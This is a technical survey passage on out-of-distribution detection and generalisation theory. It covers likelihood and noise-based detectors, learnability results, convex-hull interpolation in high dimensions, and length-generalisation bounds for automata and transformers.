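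In the example with 1,000 normal numbers, the list of zeros has a score of about 500. For real samples, −log p(x) varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 22, so the test easily rejects the zeros. But a list of 1,000 ones lies at a distance of exactly √1000 from the origin, so its score is about zero, the best possible, even though it clearly doesn't look like a random sample. The typicality test uses only one number per input, and very different inputs can have the same number.

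Researchers also disagree about the failures that typicality is supposed to explain. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the failures on images come from estimation error, meaning that the fitted density is wrong. If so, the true density of CIFAR-10 at an image of a house number could be close to zero, and a good enough model would need no correction. The examples with normal distributions don't refute this, because they prove only that a perfect density can mislead, not that it does for photographs. The true density of CIFAR-10 images is unknown, so nobody can check directly. Other researchers blame low-level features that data sets share, such as smooth patches, which affect the likelihood more than the subject of the picture does.

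Bomatter and colleagues try to avoid using the likelihood. They take a flow that turns random noise into images and run it backwards on the image in question. If the image came from the training distribution and the flow is accurate, the result should look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image therefore gives enough numbers for a statistical test. One statistic measures whether the numbers have the expected bell-shaped distribution, a test that a list of 1,000 ones would fail. Another measures whether neighbouring numbers are related. Both are compared with their values on familiar images set aside for calibration, and the more unusual of the two gives the final score.

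Each result in the table is the probability that a random image from the unfamiliar data set is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
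| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

A score of 0.105 is far worse than guessing, so one could get 0.895 by treating high likelihood as a sign that an input is out of distribution. But the same reversal would turn the 0.980 in the third row into 0.020, and one can't tell from the training data which direction is right. Using typicality instead improves the score in the first row but gives less than 0.5 in the second, because the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images vary so widely that faces, whose likelihoods fall in a narrower range in the middle, look more typical than many CIFAR-10 images.

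The noise test is best in every row but one, where all three methods are nearly perfect. Its score of 0.671 for faces is still weak, since about one comparison in three comes out the wrong way. The test also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, because the flow doesn't turn large uniform patches into proper noise. The two statistics check only two properties of random noise, so an unfamiliar image can pass both.

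Image processing can distort results like these. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so researchers have to bring them to the same size. Bomatter and colleagues shrink the CelebA photographs. They cite an earlier detector that scored 0.999 on this pair when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA photographs. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images made them blurry, and the detector could tell the two sets apart by the blur.

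The noise test's threshold can be set using only familiar images so that it rejects at most, say, 5% of them, but this doesn't guarantee any limit on the share of unfamiliar images it misses. Li (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argues that density estimation and generative models have fundamental limitations for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Learning the boundary from samples

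Whether any method could guarantee a low rate of misses is a question for learning theory. Fang and colleagues (2022) stated it formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended their results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

The learner sees samples from one distribution, D_in, and none from a second one, D_out. It returns a detector that accepts some inputs and rejects the rest. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from D_out, so the detector's risk is

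(1 − α) × (share of D_in rejected) + α × (share of D_out accepted)

The learner also knows a list, which may be infinite, of the possible pairs (D_in, D_out). Detection is *uniformly learnable* if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every pair on the list. It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the learner always eventually stops with a good enough detector, but no fixed number of samples is enough for every pair.

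If the two distributions overlap, even a detector designed with full knowledge of both makes mistakes. For the two normal distributions with α = ½, the best rule is to accept every input below 1.5, which is wrong 6.7% of the time. Theorists therefore often assume *disjoint supports*, meaning no input is in the support of both distributions. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) objects that real-world OOD distributions may be too ill-defined for a strict separation.

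When there are few possible inputs, disjoint supports are enough for detection. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the support of D_in can include any of them. A detector that accepts only the numbers it has seen in draws from D_in never accepts an input from D_out. The share of D_in that it rejects is the missing mass, which after n draws is on average at most 100/(e · n), where e is about 2.72. This bound falls below 1% after about 3,700 draws.

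On a continuous space, this detector would reject practically everything, because new samples almost never repeat old ones. Fang and colleagues proved that disjoint supports are not enough for uniform learning on such a space if the set of allowed detectors is limited in a standard way. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that even non-uniform learning is impossible there, with any detector allowed.

Suppose D_in is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. After finitely many draws, a successful learner must accept almost the whole interval. But the same draws could have come from a distribution over a trillion scattered points in the interval, with D_out concentrated in the gaps between them. A learner that accepts the interval would then accept nearly everything from D_out, while one that accepts only the points it has seen would fail when D_in is uniform. No finite sample reliably distinguishes the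 two cases, because the second distribution can always have more points. Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learning method has a risk of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of D_in and D_out with disjoint supports. With α = 0.1, that bound is 0.09, only slightly below the risk of 0.1 from accepting every input.

The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the set of allowed detectors contains a perfect detector and has finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the set can label in every possible way, and in ordinary classification a finite value guarantees learnability. The counterexample uses detectors that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This set has a VC dimension of 1, about as simple as a useful set can be, but detection is still not learnable.

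The positive results add assumptions that justify accepting inputs the learner hasn't seen. If the supports of D_in and D_out are more than a known distance τ apart, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training sample without ever accepting an input from D_out. The share of D_in it rejects shrinks as samples accumulate. If the support of D_in also has a known maximum width, the detection problem is uniformly learnable. Fang and colleagues had proved a similar result for a bounded input space.

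A rough count shows how many samples this could require. If floor areas range from 600 to 3,000 square feet and the gap is 100, the range can be divided into 24 cells, each 100 wide. One sample in a cell is enough to accept all of it, so the bound on the missing mass applies to cells, and about 900 draws bring the average share of rejected houses below 1%. If the inputs are instead points in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the gap is 0.5, the cells must be small enough that any two points in one are within 0.5 of each other. This takes a grid of about 280 million cells, for which the same bound gives about 10 billion draws. This is an upper limit, and far fewer draws would be enough if the data occupied only a small part of the cube.

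Detection can also be learnable when the supports are very close together, if one of the two densities is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. If D_in has a smooth density, the density fades out gradually towards the edge of its support, so little of its probability lies near D_out. The learner can then estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough. If D_out has the smooth density, only a little of its probability can lie close to a training sample, so the learner can accept small balls around the samples without accepting much of D_out. In both cases, detection is non-uniformly learnable, and uniformly learnable if the support of D_in has a known maximum width. In two or more dimensions, a convex support makes detection learnable only if D_in also has a density, and then only non-uniformly.

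Density can thus locate the boundary under the right assumptions, despite its failures on images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and popular benchmarks have this kind of structure, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the features of a well-trained network. They leave testing this to later work. Their detectors for separated supports need the value of τ in advance, which can't be determined from a training sample because the sample contains no inputs from the other side of the gap.

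## Out of distribution defined by geometry or by meaning

The detectors that Garov and Chaudhuri designed for separated supports accept every input close to a training example. Another way to draw the boundary is to accept every input that lies between training examples. To make "between" precise, take the training inputs x₁ to x_N and form a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1

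The *convex hull* of the training sample is the set of all such averages. For single numbers, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band around them. A prediction for an input in the hull is an *interpolation*, and a prediction for any other input is an *extrapolation*. (Researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it has no error on its training examples, but that is a different idea.)

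If the houses in the sales records range from 650 to 2,900 square feet, a house of 2,000 requires interpolation and a house of 5,000 requires extrapolation. A house of 2,950 also requires extrapolation, although it lies in the support, because the hull depends on which houses happened to sell. The support here is a single unbroken interval, so the hull and the support differ only near its ends, but they can differ almost everywhere when each input consists of many numbers.

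### The hull in many dimensions

Ruis's post *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, about a research paper of the same name, gives a simple picture of why new points are less likely to fall inside the hull of the training points as the number of dimensions grows. A square with sides of length 1 covers a ninth of a square with sides of length 3, while a cube with sides of length 1 fills only a twenty-seventh of a cube with sides of length 3. In simulations with normally distributed points in two dimensions, a new point has about a 50% chance of falling inside the hull of 10 training points. In seven dimensions, it takes about 250 training points to give the same chance.

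*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the paper states it, when the dimension d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10^13 training points.

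That figure is much too low, because Bárány and Füredi were answering a different question. They asked when every point in a sample lies outside the hull of the others. A single exception breaks that condition, so it can fail even when any particular new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull of the sample.

In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, about half the volume lies more than 0.993 from the centre, because 0.993^100 is about one half. A flat cut through a new point at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre, separates a small cap from the rest of the ball. If no training point lies in the cap, the convex hull of the training points is entirely on the other side of the cut, so the new point is outside it. The cap fits into a ball of radius 0.12, so it has at most 0.12^100 of the volume, or about 10^−92. If 1.1 × 10^13 training points are drawn uniformly from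 the ball, the chance that any of them lands in the cap is at most about 10^−79.

*Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) gives thresholds that do answer the question. They are about d^(d/2) points for a ball and 2.14^d for a cube, or roughly 10^100 and 10^33 in 100 dimensions. These figures are approximate because the thresholds are limits for large d, but no data set comes near either. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case.

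They also measured how often test images fall inside the training hull for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to fewer numbers, either by keeping only a patch from the centre or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more numbers. They stopped at 147 numbers per image, which is 19% of the total for MNIST, 5% for CIFAR-10 and less than 1% for ImageNet.

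Testing whole images instead of central patches would not have put more images inside the hull. If an image is a weighted average of training images, its central patch is the same weighted average of their central patches. An image whose patch is outside the hull of the training patches is therefore outside the hull of the whole training images, and the share of images inside the hull cannot rise as the patch grows.

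### What follows if every test is an extrapolation

Balestriero and colleagues use these results to argue against the common belief that models do well by interpolating. They define extrapolation as prediction outside the hull, and claim that with any realistic amount of data, almost every new high-dimensional input is outside it. They add that current models do very well on new inputs, sometimes better than people. So a model can extrapolate in this sense and still perform well.

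The paper's claim about new inputs is too broad as stated, since it covers any data set with more than 100 dimensions. In one of the paper's own simulations, the data filled a flat four-dimensional part of a larger space, and adding dimensions to the larger space made no difference.

This benefit doesn't extend to curved data. One number is enough to describe a point's position on a circle, but a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones. The same problem arises with yes-or-no features. The eight kinds of oatmeal in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example correspond to the corners of a cube, and an untasted kind is always outside the convex hull of the tasted ones. For photographs, the measurements support the claim directly.

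The conclusion then follows, at least for the hull as a yes-or-no test, because the test can't separate easy inputs from hard ones if nearly all of them are on the same side. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and all 10,000 are outside the hull. Every success and every failure is an extrapolation, so learning that an image is outside leaves its estimated chance of error at 5%.

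Distance from the hull might still be informative. A test photograph could lie just outside the hull and a picture of random static much further out, but the yes-or-no test gives the same result for both. Balestriero and colleagues do not rule out using distance, since they hope for a better geometrical definition. The abstract of *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* also describes extrapolation as a matter of degree, and reports that its extent is negligible on tasks where deep learning has no advantage over simple models.

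### The hull in a learned feature space

One reply is that the hull should not be drawn in pixel space. Averaging two photographs of cats produces a double exposure, and nobody expects a classifier to work by comparing images with double exposures. A neural network first turns the image into a representation, which is a list of numbers called features. A linear readout then turns these features into a score for each class.

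The hull is clearly useful there because the readout's score for a weighted average of training points is the weighted average of their scores. If every training example of a cat scores above the threshold for "cat", so does every point in the hull of those examples.

To test the reply, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, an image classifier with 512 features, trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. For comparison, they did the same with random mixtures of pixels.

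| Test images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features | 30 random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% | 22% |

The shares could only be lower with all 512 features, for the same reason as with the patches. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even fewer images fell inside the hull with the trained features than with the random mixtures. *Extrapolation Frameworks* reports that test images also fall considerably outside the hull in a ResNet's last hidden layer, even though that layer has only 64 features.

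The hull may fail here because it gives every direction in the feature space equal standing, while a readout's score depends on only one direction. Take a readout that somebody fixed before drawing the data. The chance that a new input scores higher or lower than all N training inputs is at most 2/(N + 1), which is 0.004% for 50,000 images. So almost every test image is an extrapolation in the full space and an interpolation in the one direction that determines the score. (A readout fitted to the training images doesn't have this guarantee, because the fitting can push their scores away from those of new images.)

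*Extrapolation Frameworks* proposes reserving "extrapolation" for predictions outside the hull but "within the specific scope defined by the training data". This seems a reasonable description of what image classifiers do, but it requires a separate definition of the scope.

### Gaps inside the hull

The hull can also include values that the training distribution never produces. If the training numbers come from 0 to 39 and from 60 to 99, their hull contains 50. Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, calls such values *inside* OOD. The definition applies to one feature at a time and works with any detector that can flag a value as unfamiliar. A flagged value is inside OOD if the training data contain both a smaller and a larger value, and *outside* OOD otherwise.

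Lazebnik's example is a model of men's heights fitted on Bolivia and the Netherlands, where the averages are 163.0 and 183.8 centimetres. The averages of most other countries lie in between, so the model would do poorly on them. The training data has a gap between the two averages only if each input is a country rather than a man. With the standard deviations that Lazebnik cites, about 5% of Bolivian men are taller than 172 centimetres and about 5% of Dutch men are shorter than that, so the training data does include men of about that height.

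The definition is also sensitive to outliers. If 999 training values lie between 0 and 1 and one lies at a million, a value of 10 counts as inside OOD. Lazebnik offers a more robust version that requires more computation, but uses the simple one in the experiments. Checking one feature at a time also misses unfamiliar combinations. A house of 2,900 square feet with one bedroom isn't flagged, because its size and number of bedrooms are each familiar, even if every large house in the records has at least four bedrooms.

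Lazebnik generated artificial data sets with two separate ranges of observed values for each feature, and used an automatic tool to choose a good model for each data set. On average, inputs beyond the outer ends of these ranges raised the error more than inputs in the gap between them, whether the data had one, two, three or ten features. However, the target functions were random formulas with noise, and the features were continuous and generated independently of one another. The result is therefore an average over problems generated in one way, and a target function that behaves unusually in the gap could reverse it.

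### How many test inputs are really outside

When researchers generate their own data, they know the support exactly and can calculate how many of their test inputs lie outside it. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that learn to sort lists of numbers or compute running totals.

To make a training list, they drew a lower and an upper bound at random between −2 and 2, and drew each number in the list uniformly between those bounds. Any list with all its numbers between −2 and 2 can arise this way, so the support is a square for lists of length 2 and a higher-dimensional cube for longer lists. For the test lists, they scaled the range for the bounds by a factor c, to between −2c and 2c, and discarded every pair of bounds that were both between −2 and 2.

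This doesn't guarantee that a test list is outside the support. If the bounds are −1 and 3, a list of two numbers might still be (0, 1.5). There are three cases to consider:

- One bound is in the training range and the other is not. This has probability 2/(c + 1), and all the numbers can still land in the training range.
- Both bounds are beyond the training range on the same side. This has probability (c − 1)/(2(c + 1)), and no number can land in the training range.
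- The bounds are beyond the training range on opposite sides. This has the same probability, and all the numbers can again land in the training range.

Back de Luca and colleagues bound the chance of a list inside the support in each case, weight the bounds by these probabilities and add them up. For lists of length 2 and a factor of 2, the chance is at most 0.4375, or about 0.44. Working out the integrals exactly gives about 0.38. For lists of length n ≥ 3, a simple form of their bound is

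2 / ((c² − 1)(n − 1)) + 2 / ((c² − 1)(n − 1)(n − 2))

With length 8 and a factor of 10, this comes to 0.0029 + 0.0005 = 0.0034. The chance falls as the list gets longer because every number in it must be in the training range, and it falls as c grows because the bounds are usually further apart.

The difference affects how to interpret the test results. Suppose a network fails on 1% of lists in the support and 50% of lists outside it. With length 2 and a factor of 2, 38% of the lists in the "out-of-distribution" test would be in the support, so the measured failure rate would be about 31%. With length 8 and a factor of 10, it would be almost exactly 50%.

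### Inputs that belong to no known class

Nobody can write down the support in this way for photographs, so benchmarks for OOD detection mostly define OOD by meaning instead. An input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. The photograph of a bridge is therefore OOD for the program that distinguishes cats from dogs. This definition depends on the output space as well as the input, since adding "bridge" to the classes would make the photograph in-distribution.

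Defining out of distribution by meaning also gives a different boundary from the support of the training distribution. An elephant cut out of coloured paper belongs to a known class if "elephant" is one, even if no training picture looks like it, while a photograph can closely resemble the training pictures and still have a new label.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that benchmarks that treat every new label as OOD include many images whose content fits a known class. "African elephant" may be a known class while "African bush elephant" counts as unknown. "Corn" and "food" overlap. A picture labelled "athlete" may show someone wearing a T-shirt, although "T-shirt" is a known class. Filtering these images by hand takes a lot of work and depends on the judgement of whoever does it.

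Long and colleagues compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, they argue that no exact amount of difference makes an image OOD. They therefore measure how far an image has shifted from the training data instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

Long and colleagues measured two kinds of shift, in an image's subject and in its style. They call the second "covariate shift", a narrower use of the term than the usual one. They started from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They wrote short texts that differed only in subject or only in style, and used them to learn a rotation of this space that puts subject in one half of the coordinates and style in the other. A test image's shift in each half is its distance, in those coordinates, from the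 nearest image in ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. They divided each kind of shift into eight levels and sorted images from the larger ImageNet-21K into the resulting 64 groups.

They tested eight detectors on these groups. Most did much better as the subject became less familiar, gaining almost 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. The measure is the same as in the noise-test table, where guessing gives 50%. Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, changed little. A single score for a whole benchmark would hide this pattern, and could make a detector look better simply because the benchmark contained more bridges and fewer elephants.

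Style had less effect on the ImageNet images. But Long and colleagues also generated pictures in more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, and many detectors flagged them more often as the style grew stranger. One detector, MDS, responded slightly more to style than to subject. That is a fault in a detector meant to find unknown classes, but not in one meant to find pictures unlike the training data.

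### A matter of degree

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 likewise treats all generalisation as a continuous spectrum that depends on how far one can correctly extrapolate from what one has seen. Treating "out of distribution" as a fixed category, shash42 argues, leads people to misunderstand each other.

The case for treating out-of-distribution as a matter of degree is strongest where the boundary depends on words like "elephant" or "food", and weaker where a known process generates the inputs. For example, a list containing 2.01 is outside Back de Luca and colleagues' training support, while a list whose largest number is 1.99 can be inside it. That boundary is sharp, even if crossing it has little effect on the network's answer.

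Measuring degrees of shift also requires someone to choose a scale. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. If so, the two detectors might track a real shift closely and still look insensitive to it, because CLIP's scale doesn't measure that shift. A different model, or a different way of dividing its coordinates, could rank the same photographs differently. A program that has to answer or decline still needs a cut-off on the scale, though the harm a wrong answer would do can help to set it.

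Even with an agreed scale for measuring shift, a larger shift does not always mean a larger error. In the house example where each square foot beyond 3,000 adds only $50, the straight line is $15,000 too high at 3,100 square feet and $300,000 too high at 5,000, so distance from the training range predicts the error well. But the function that labels even numbers correctly below 50 and returns 0 from 50 upwards is as wrong at 50, one step beyond the training range, as it is at 98.

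## What the observed region settles about the rest

No amount of data from below 50 can distinguish the rule "even" from the rule "even and below 50". But if the learner knew the second rule was not a candidate, the same data might determine every label from 50 upwards. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They leave out sampling and noise, give the learner every label in a finite region, and ask whether those labels determine the target function everywhere else.

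One motivating case is addition. A model trained on five-digit sums may get all of them right and still fail on six-digit sums. A model that fails this way has matched a pattern in the data rather than the rule for adding numbers of any length.

### A region that grows

The input space is countably infinite, meaning that one could list its members one after another, as with the whole numbers or all finite strings of letters. (Exact floor areas are too numerous for such a list.) Each input has one correct label, 0 or 1, and the target belongs to a hypothesis class that the learner knows. A *domain hierarchy* is a sequence of finite regions

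X₁ ⊂ X₂ ⊂ X₃ ⊂ …

Each region contains the previous one and at least one new input, and every input eventually appears in some region. At level n, the learner receives the label of every input in X_n and must return a function on the whole space.

The regions might contain all strings up to length n, all problems up to some difficulty, or the members of the first n populations studied. X_n corresponds to the training sample S. Without a distribution, there is no support and no boundary between T and O, only a remainder whose labels the learner hasn't seen.

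The learner has *identified* the target at level n if, at level n and every later level, it returns exactly the target, with no wrong label anywhere in the space.

### What the required level may depend on

Yang and colleagues distinguish four goals. Each requires a single learner to work for every target in the class and every hierarchy, but the goals differ in what the required level may depend on.

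| Goal | The level may depend on | Possible exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| A1, non-uniform | the target and the hierarchy | the class is countable |
| A2, target-uniform | the hierarchy only | the class is finite |
| A3, domain-uniform | the target only | the input space is finite |
| A4, uniform | neither | the input space is finite |

The conditions for A3 and A4 assume a class with more than two functions.

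For A1, if the functions in the class can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the learner can return the first one that fits all the labels so far. If the target is h₇, each of the six earlier functions disagrees with it on some input. Those inputs have all appeared by some level, and from then on the learner returns h₇. Conversely, a learner that identifies every target does so each time from a finite set of labelled inputs. There are only countably many such sets, so the class is countable.

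This argument goes back to Gold's 1967 work on *identification in the limit*. Gold's learner sees examples one at a time and revises its guess after each. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on a right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces a non-statistical tradition to this work and to Putnam's from 1963.

Gold's learner doesn't have to indicate when it has finished, and often it couldn't. Yang and colleagues give the example of a class that contains "always 0" and, for each whole number i, the function that returns 1 for i and 0 for everything else. If "always 0" is the target and comes first on the learner's list, the learner is right from the start because of that order. No finite number of labels can confirm that it is right, because even after a million 0s, infinitely many other functions still fit, each with its single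 1 at an input not yet labeled.

A2 requires one level N that works for every target. If two functions have the same labels throughout X_N, any learner returns the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one. So no two functions in the class can label X_N the same way. Since X_N has only finitely many labellings (2^20, or about a million, if it contains 20 inputs), the class must be finite. Conversely, if the class is finite, some level includes, for each pair of functions, an input on which they disagree, and that level is enough.

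For A3 and A4, the learner must choose a level before seeing the hierarchy. This is similar to fixing a sample size that works for every distribution in statistical learning theory. For almost every class, however, no single level works for every hierarchy.

### Three functions and two labels

Given any three functions in the class, at each input at least two of them agree, because there are only two labels. So the three sets of inputs on which each pair agrees together cover the input space. If the space is infinite, these sets can't all be finite, so some pair of functions agrees on infinitely many inputs.

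For any number M, we can take M training inputs from that infinite set. Both functions give these inputs the same labels, so the learner returns the same answer whichever function is the target, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Letting the promised level depend on the target doesn't help, because M can exceed the levels promised for both functions.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 up. One candidate is "always 0", and another is a step function that returns 1 only above 1,000. Both return 0 on every input from 0 to 1,000, so training on those 1,001 inputs can't distinguish them. A class with only these two functions would still meet goal A4, because any 1,002 different inputs include one above 1,000, and its label identifies the target. Classes of two functions are the exception in the theorem, and they meet A4 exactly when the two functions agree on finitely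 many inputs.

If we add "always 1" as a third candidate, the exception no longer applies. "Always 1" and the step function both give every number above 1,000 the label 1, so a training region from 1,001 to a billion doesn't determine the labels of 0 to 1,000. Extending the region to a trillion wouldn't change this.

Yang and colleagues remark that their results extend to any finite number of labels, but the number of functions in the condition has to rise too. With three labels, the functions "always 0", "always 1" and "always 2" never agree, so a single labelled input identifies the target. Guaranteeing that at least two functions agree on each input takes four functions for three labels, and in general one more function than there are labels.

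The difficulty also arises on a finite space. Among any three binary functions on the numbers from 0 to 99, some pair agrees on at least 34 inputs, so a learner that has seen only the labels for 34 of those inputs can't tell the two functions apart. Goal A4 counts as possible in this case only because the learner eventually sees all 100 labels.

### Two no-free-lunch theorems

Yang and colleagues also state their result as a *no-free-lunch theorem*, the usual name for a proof that no learner works in every case. For any class of more than two functions on a countably infinite space, and any number M, one can divide the space into a training region of M inputs and a test region containing the rest, such that no learner identifies every target in the class from the training region.

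The classical no-free-lunch theorem is about large classes of functions. Sutherland's (2023) lecture notes, *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, state it in terms of VC dimension. If a class has VC dimension at least 2m, then for every learner that receives m examples and returns a function from the class, there is a target in the class and an input distribution for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

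With that VC dimension, the class can label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way. The proof makes these inputs equally likely and assigns their labels by tossing coins. After m draws, at least half of the inputs are unseen, and the learner's answer on each of these is right half the time. Its expected error, averaged over the labellings, is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, so some particular labelling gives it an expected error of at least ¼. An error can't exceed 1. If it were at most 1/8 with a probability above 6/7, its average would be below

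6/7 × 1/8 + 1/7 × 1 = 1/4

which contradicts the previous step. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook so that a computer could check it.

The class of all functions on the numbers from 0 to 99 has a VC dimension of 100, so the classical theorem applies to samples of up to 50. The class containing only "always 0", the step function and "always 1" has a VC dimension of 1, since three functions can't give two inputs all four possible labellings. The classical theorem doesn't apply to this class at any sample size. With about 410 random examples from any distribution, we can be 95% confident that any function in this class that fits them has an error below 1% on that same distribution. The partition theorem, however, applies to these three functions for every M.

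The classical difficulty thus comes from the size of the function class, and a smaller class removes it. Shrinking the class doesn't help with the new difficulty until only one or two functions are left, because that difficulty comes from where the training region lies. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for functions that return numbers. It compares two smooth functions whose overall difference is 0.0016 between −π and π but 230 between π and 3π. Extending the training interval far enough past π would separate them but would not change the classical theorem.

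An older no-free-lunch result, by Wolpert and Schaffer, averages over all targets instead of looking for one on which a method does badly. When there are two possible labels, any prediction for an unseen input is right under exactly half the targets. If all targets are equally likely, every method is therefore wrong on half of unseen inputs on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all targets as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method that takes only data as input must have some built-in bias. Many standard methods also take a hypothesis class as input, and one can still prove that some of these methods do better than others relative to the chosen class. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) repeats the common complaint that the classical theorem's worst case is a uniform distribution over inputs,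 which real data are unlikely to have.

Neither reply works against the partition theorem, because its proof doesn't assign probabilities to targets or inputs, and its learner already knows the class. Guarantees relative to a class are still possible, but if test inputs may lie outside the training region, the guarantee must also specify the region.

### Training on short strings

Some orderings of the inputs make identification easy. In *length generalisation*, the learner sees the labels of all strings up to some length and has to label longer strings correctly. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, calculate how long the training strings must be if the target is a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and labels the string according to its final state. For example, two states are enough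 to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

If the target is a finite automaton with at most q states, its outputs on strings up to length 2q − 2 determine its outputs on all longer strings. For q = 5 that is length 8, and there are 511 strings of 0s and 1s up to that length, including the empty string. There are about 312 million ways to choose the transitions and accepting states of a five-state machine, but any two of these machines that agree on the 511 strings agree on all strings.

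To see why, we can pool the states of two automata with q states each, which gives 2q states. We first sort them into two groups by the label each state gives if the string ends there. In each round, we then split any group whose members move to different groups on the same next symbol. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will. There can be at most 2q groups, and we start with two, so the sorting is complete after at most 2q − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the two automata give every string the same label.

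Chen and colleagues study a learner that returns the simplest function that fits the data, here the automaton with the fewest states. They prove that no learner can succeed with shorter strings in the worst case. The learner can find the right automaton without being given q, but without an upper limit on q there is no way to tell when the strings are long enough. Finding the smallest automaton can also take an impractical amount of computation.

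The bound of 8 holds only for the ordering by length. An automaton that rejects every string needs one state, and an automaton that accepts any string containing a 1 needs two. They disagree on the string "1", which comes early in the ordering by length. But they agree on 0, 00, 000 and every longer string of 0s. If the ordering starts with a million of these, the learner receives a million labels that fit both automata, even though the automata still have only one and two states.

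Yang and colleagues prove that this happens for every infinite class that has finitely many functions up to each level of complexity. For any growth rate, some ordering makes the required level grow faster than that rate as the allowed complexity rises. A bound on string length therefore guarantees nothing about training on easy theorems and testing on hard ones, or training on short plans and testing on long ones, even if the model is the same.

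Conversely, a helpful ordering always exists for a countable class. Yang and colleagues construct one that separates the first m functions on a list by level m. Each new level adds inputs on which the next function differs from the earlier ones, so m(m + 1)/2 inputs are enough by level m. But constructing the ordering requires knowing where the functions differ, and sometimes no program can compute that.

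Context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matched brackets, are an example. For grammars up to any given size, some finite length of training string is enough. However, Chen and colleagues prove that no program can calculate an upper bound on that length from the size of the grammar. If one could, comparing two grammars on all strings up to the bound would show whether they describe the same language, and deciding this is known to be impossible in general. Yang and colleagues extend the proof from ordering strings by length to any ordering a program can generate.

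Theorists often study transformers, the networks behind most language models, through C-RASP, a small programming language that can count symbols and compare the counts. A transformer can carry out any C-RASP program. Chen and colleagues found that for a simple class of one-layer programs, the required length grows at most with the square of the program's largest constant. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound on this length exists for the full language, but that an exponential bound exists for a fragment equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision.

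An exponential length requires a number of training examples that is doubly exponential in the size of the program, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this number to exponential for this fragment by using strings that have short compressed forms. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), it is still unknown whether any natural class between the fragment and the full language has manageable bounds.

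These bounds concern the rule that the labels determine, but a trained network may not learn that rule. The rule for an odd number of 1s needs only two states, so labels on the seven strings up to length 2 would be enough for a learner that returns the smallest automaton that fits them. Yet *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) lists this rule among those that transformers have long had trouble with, even though a transformer can express it.

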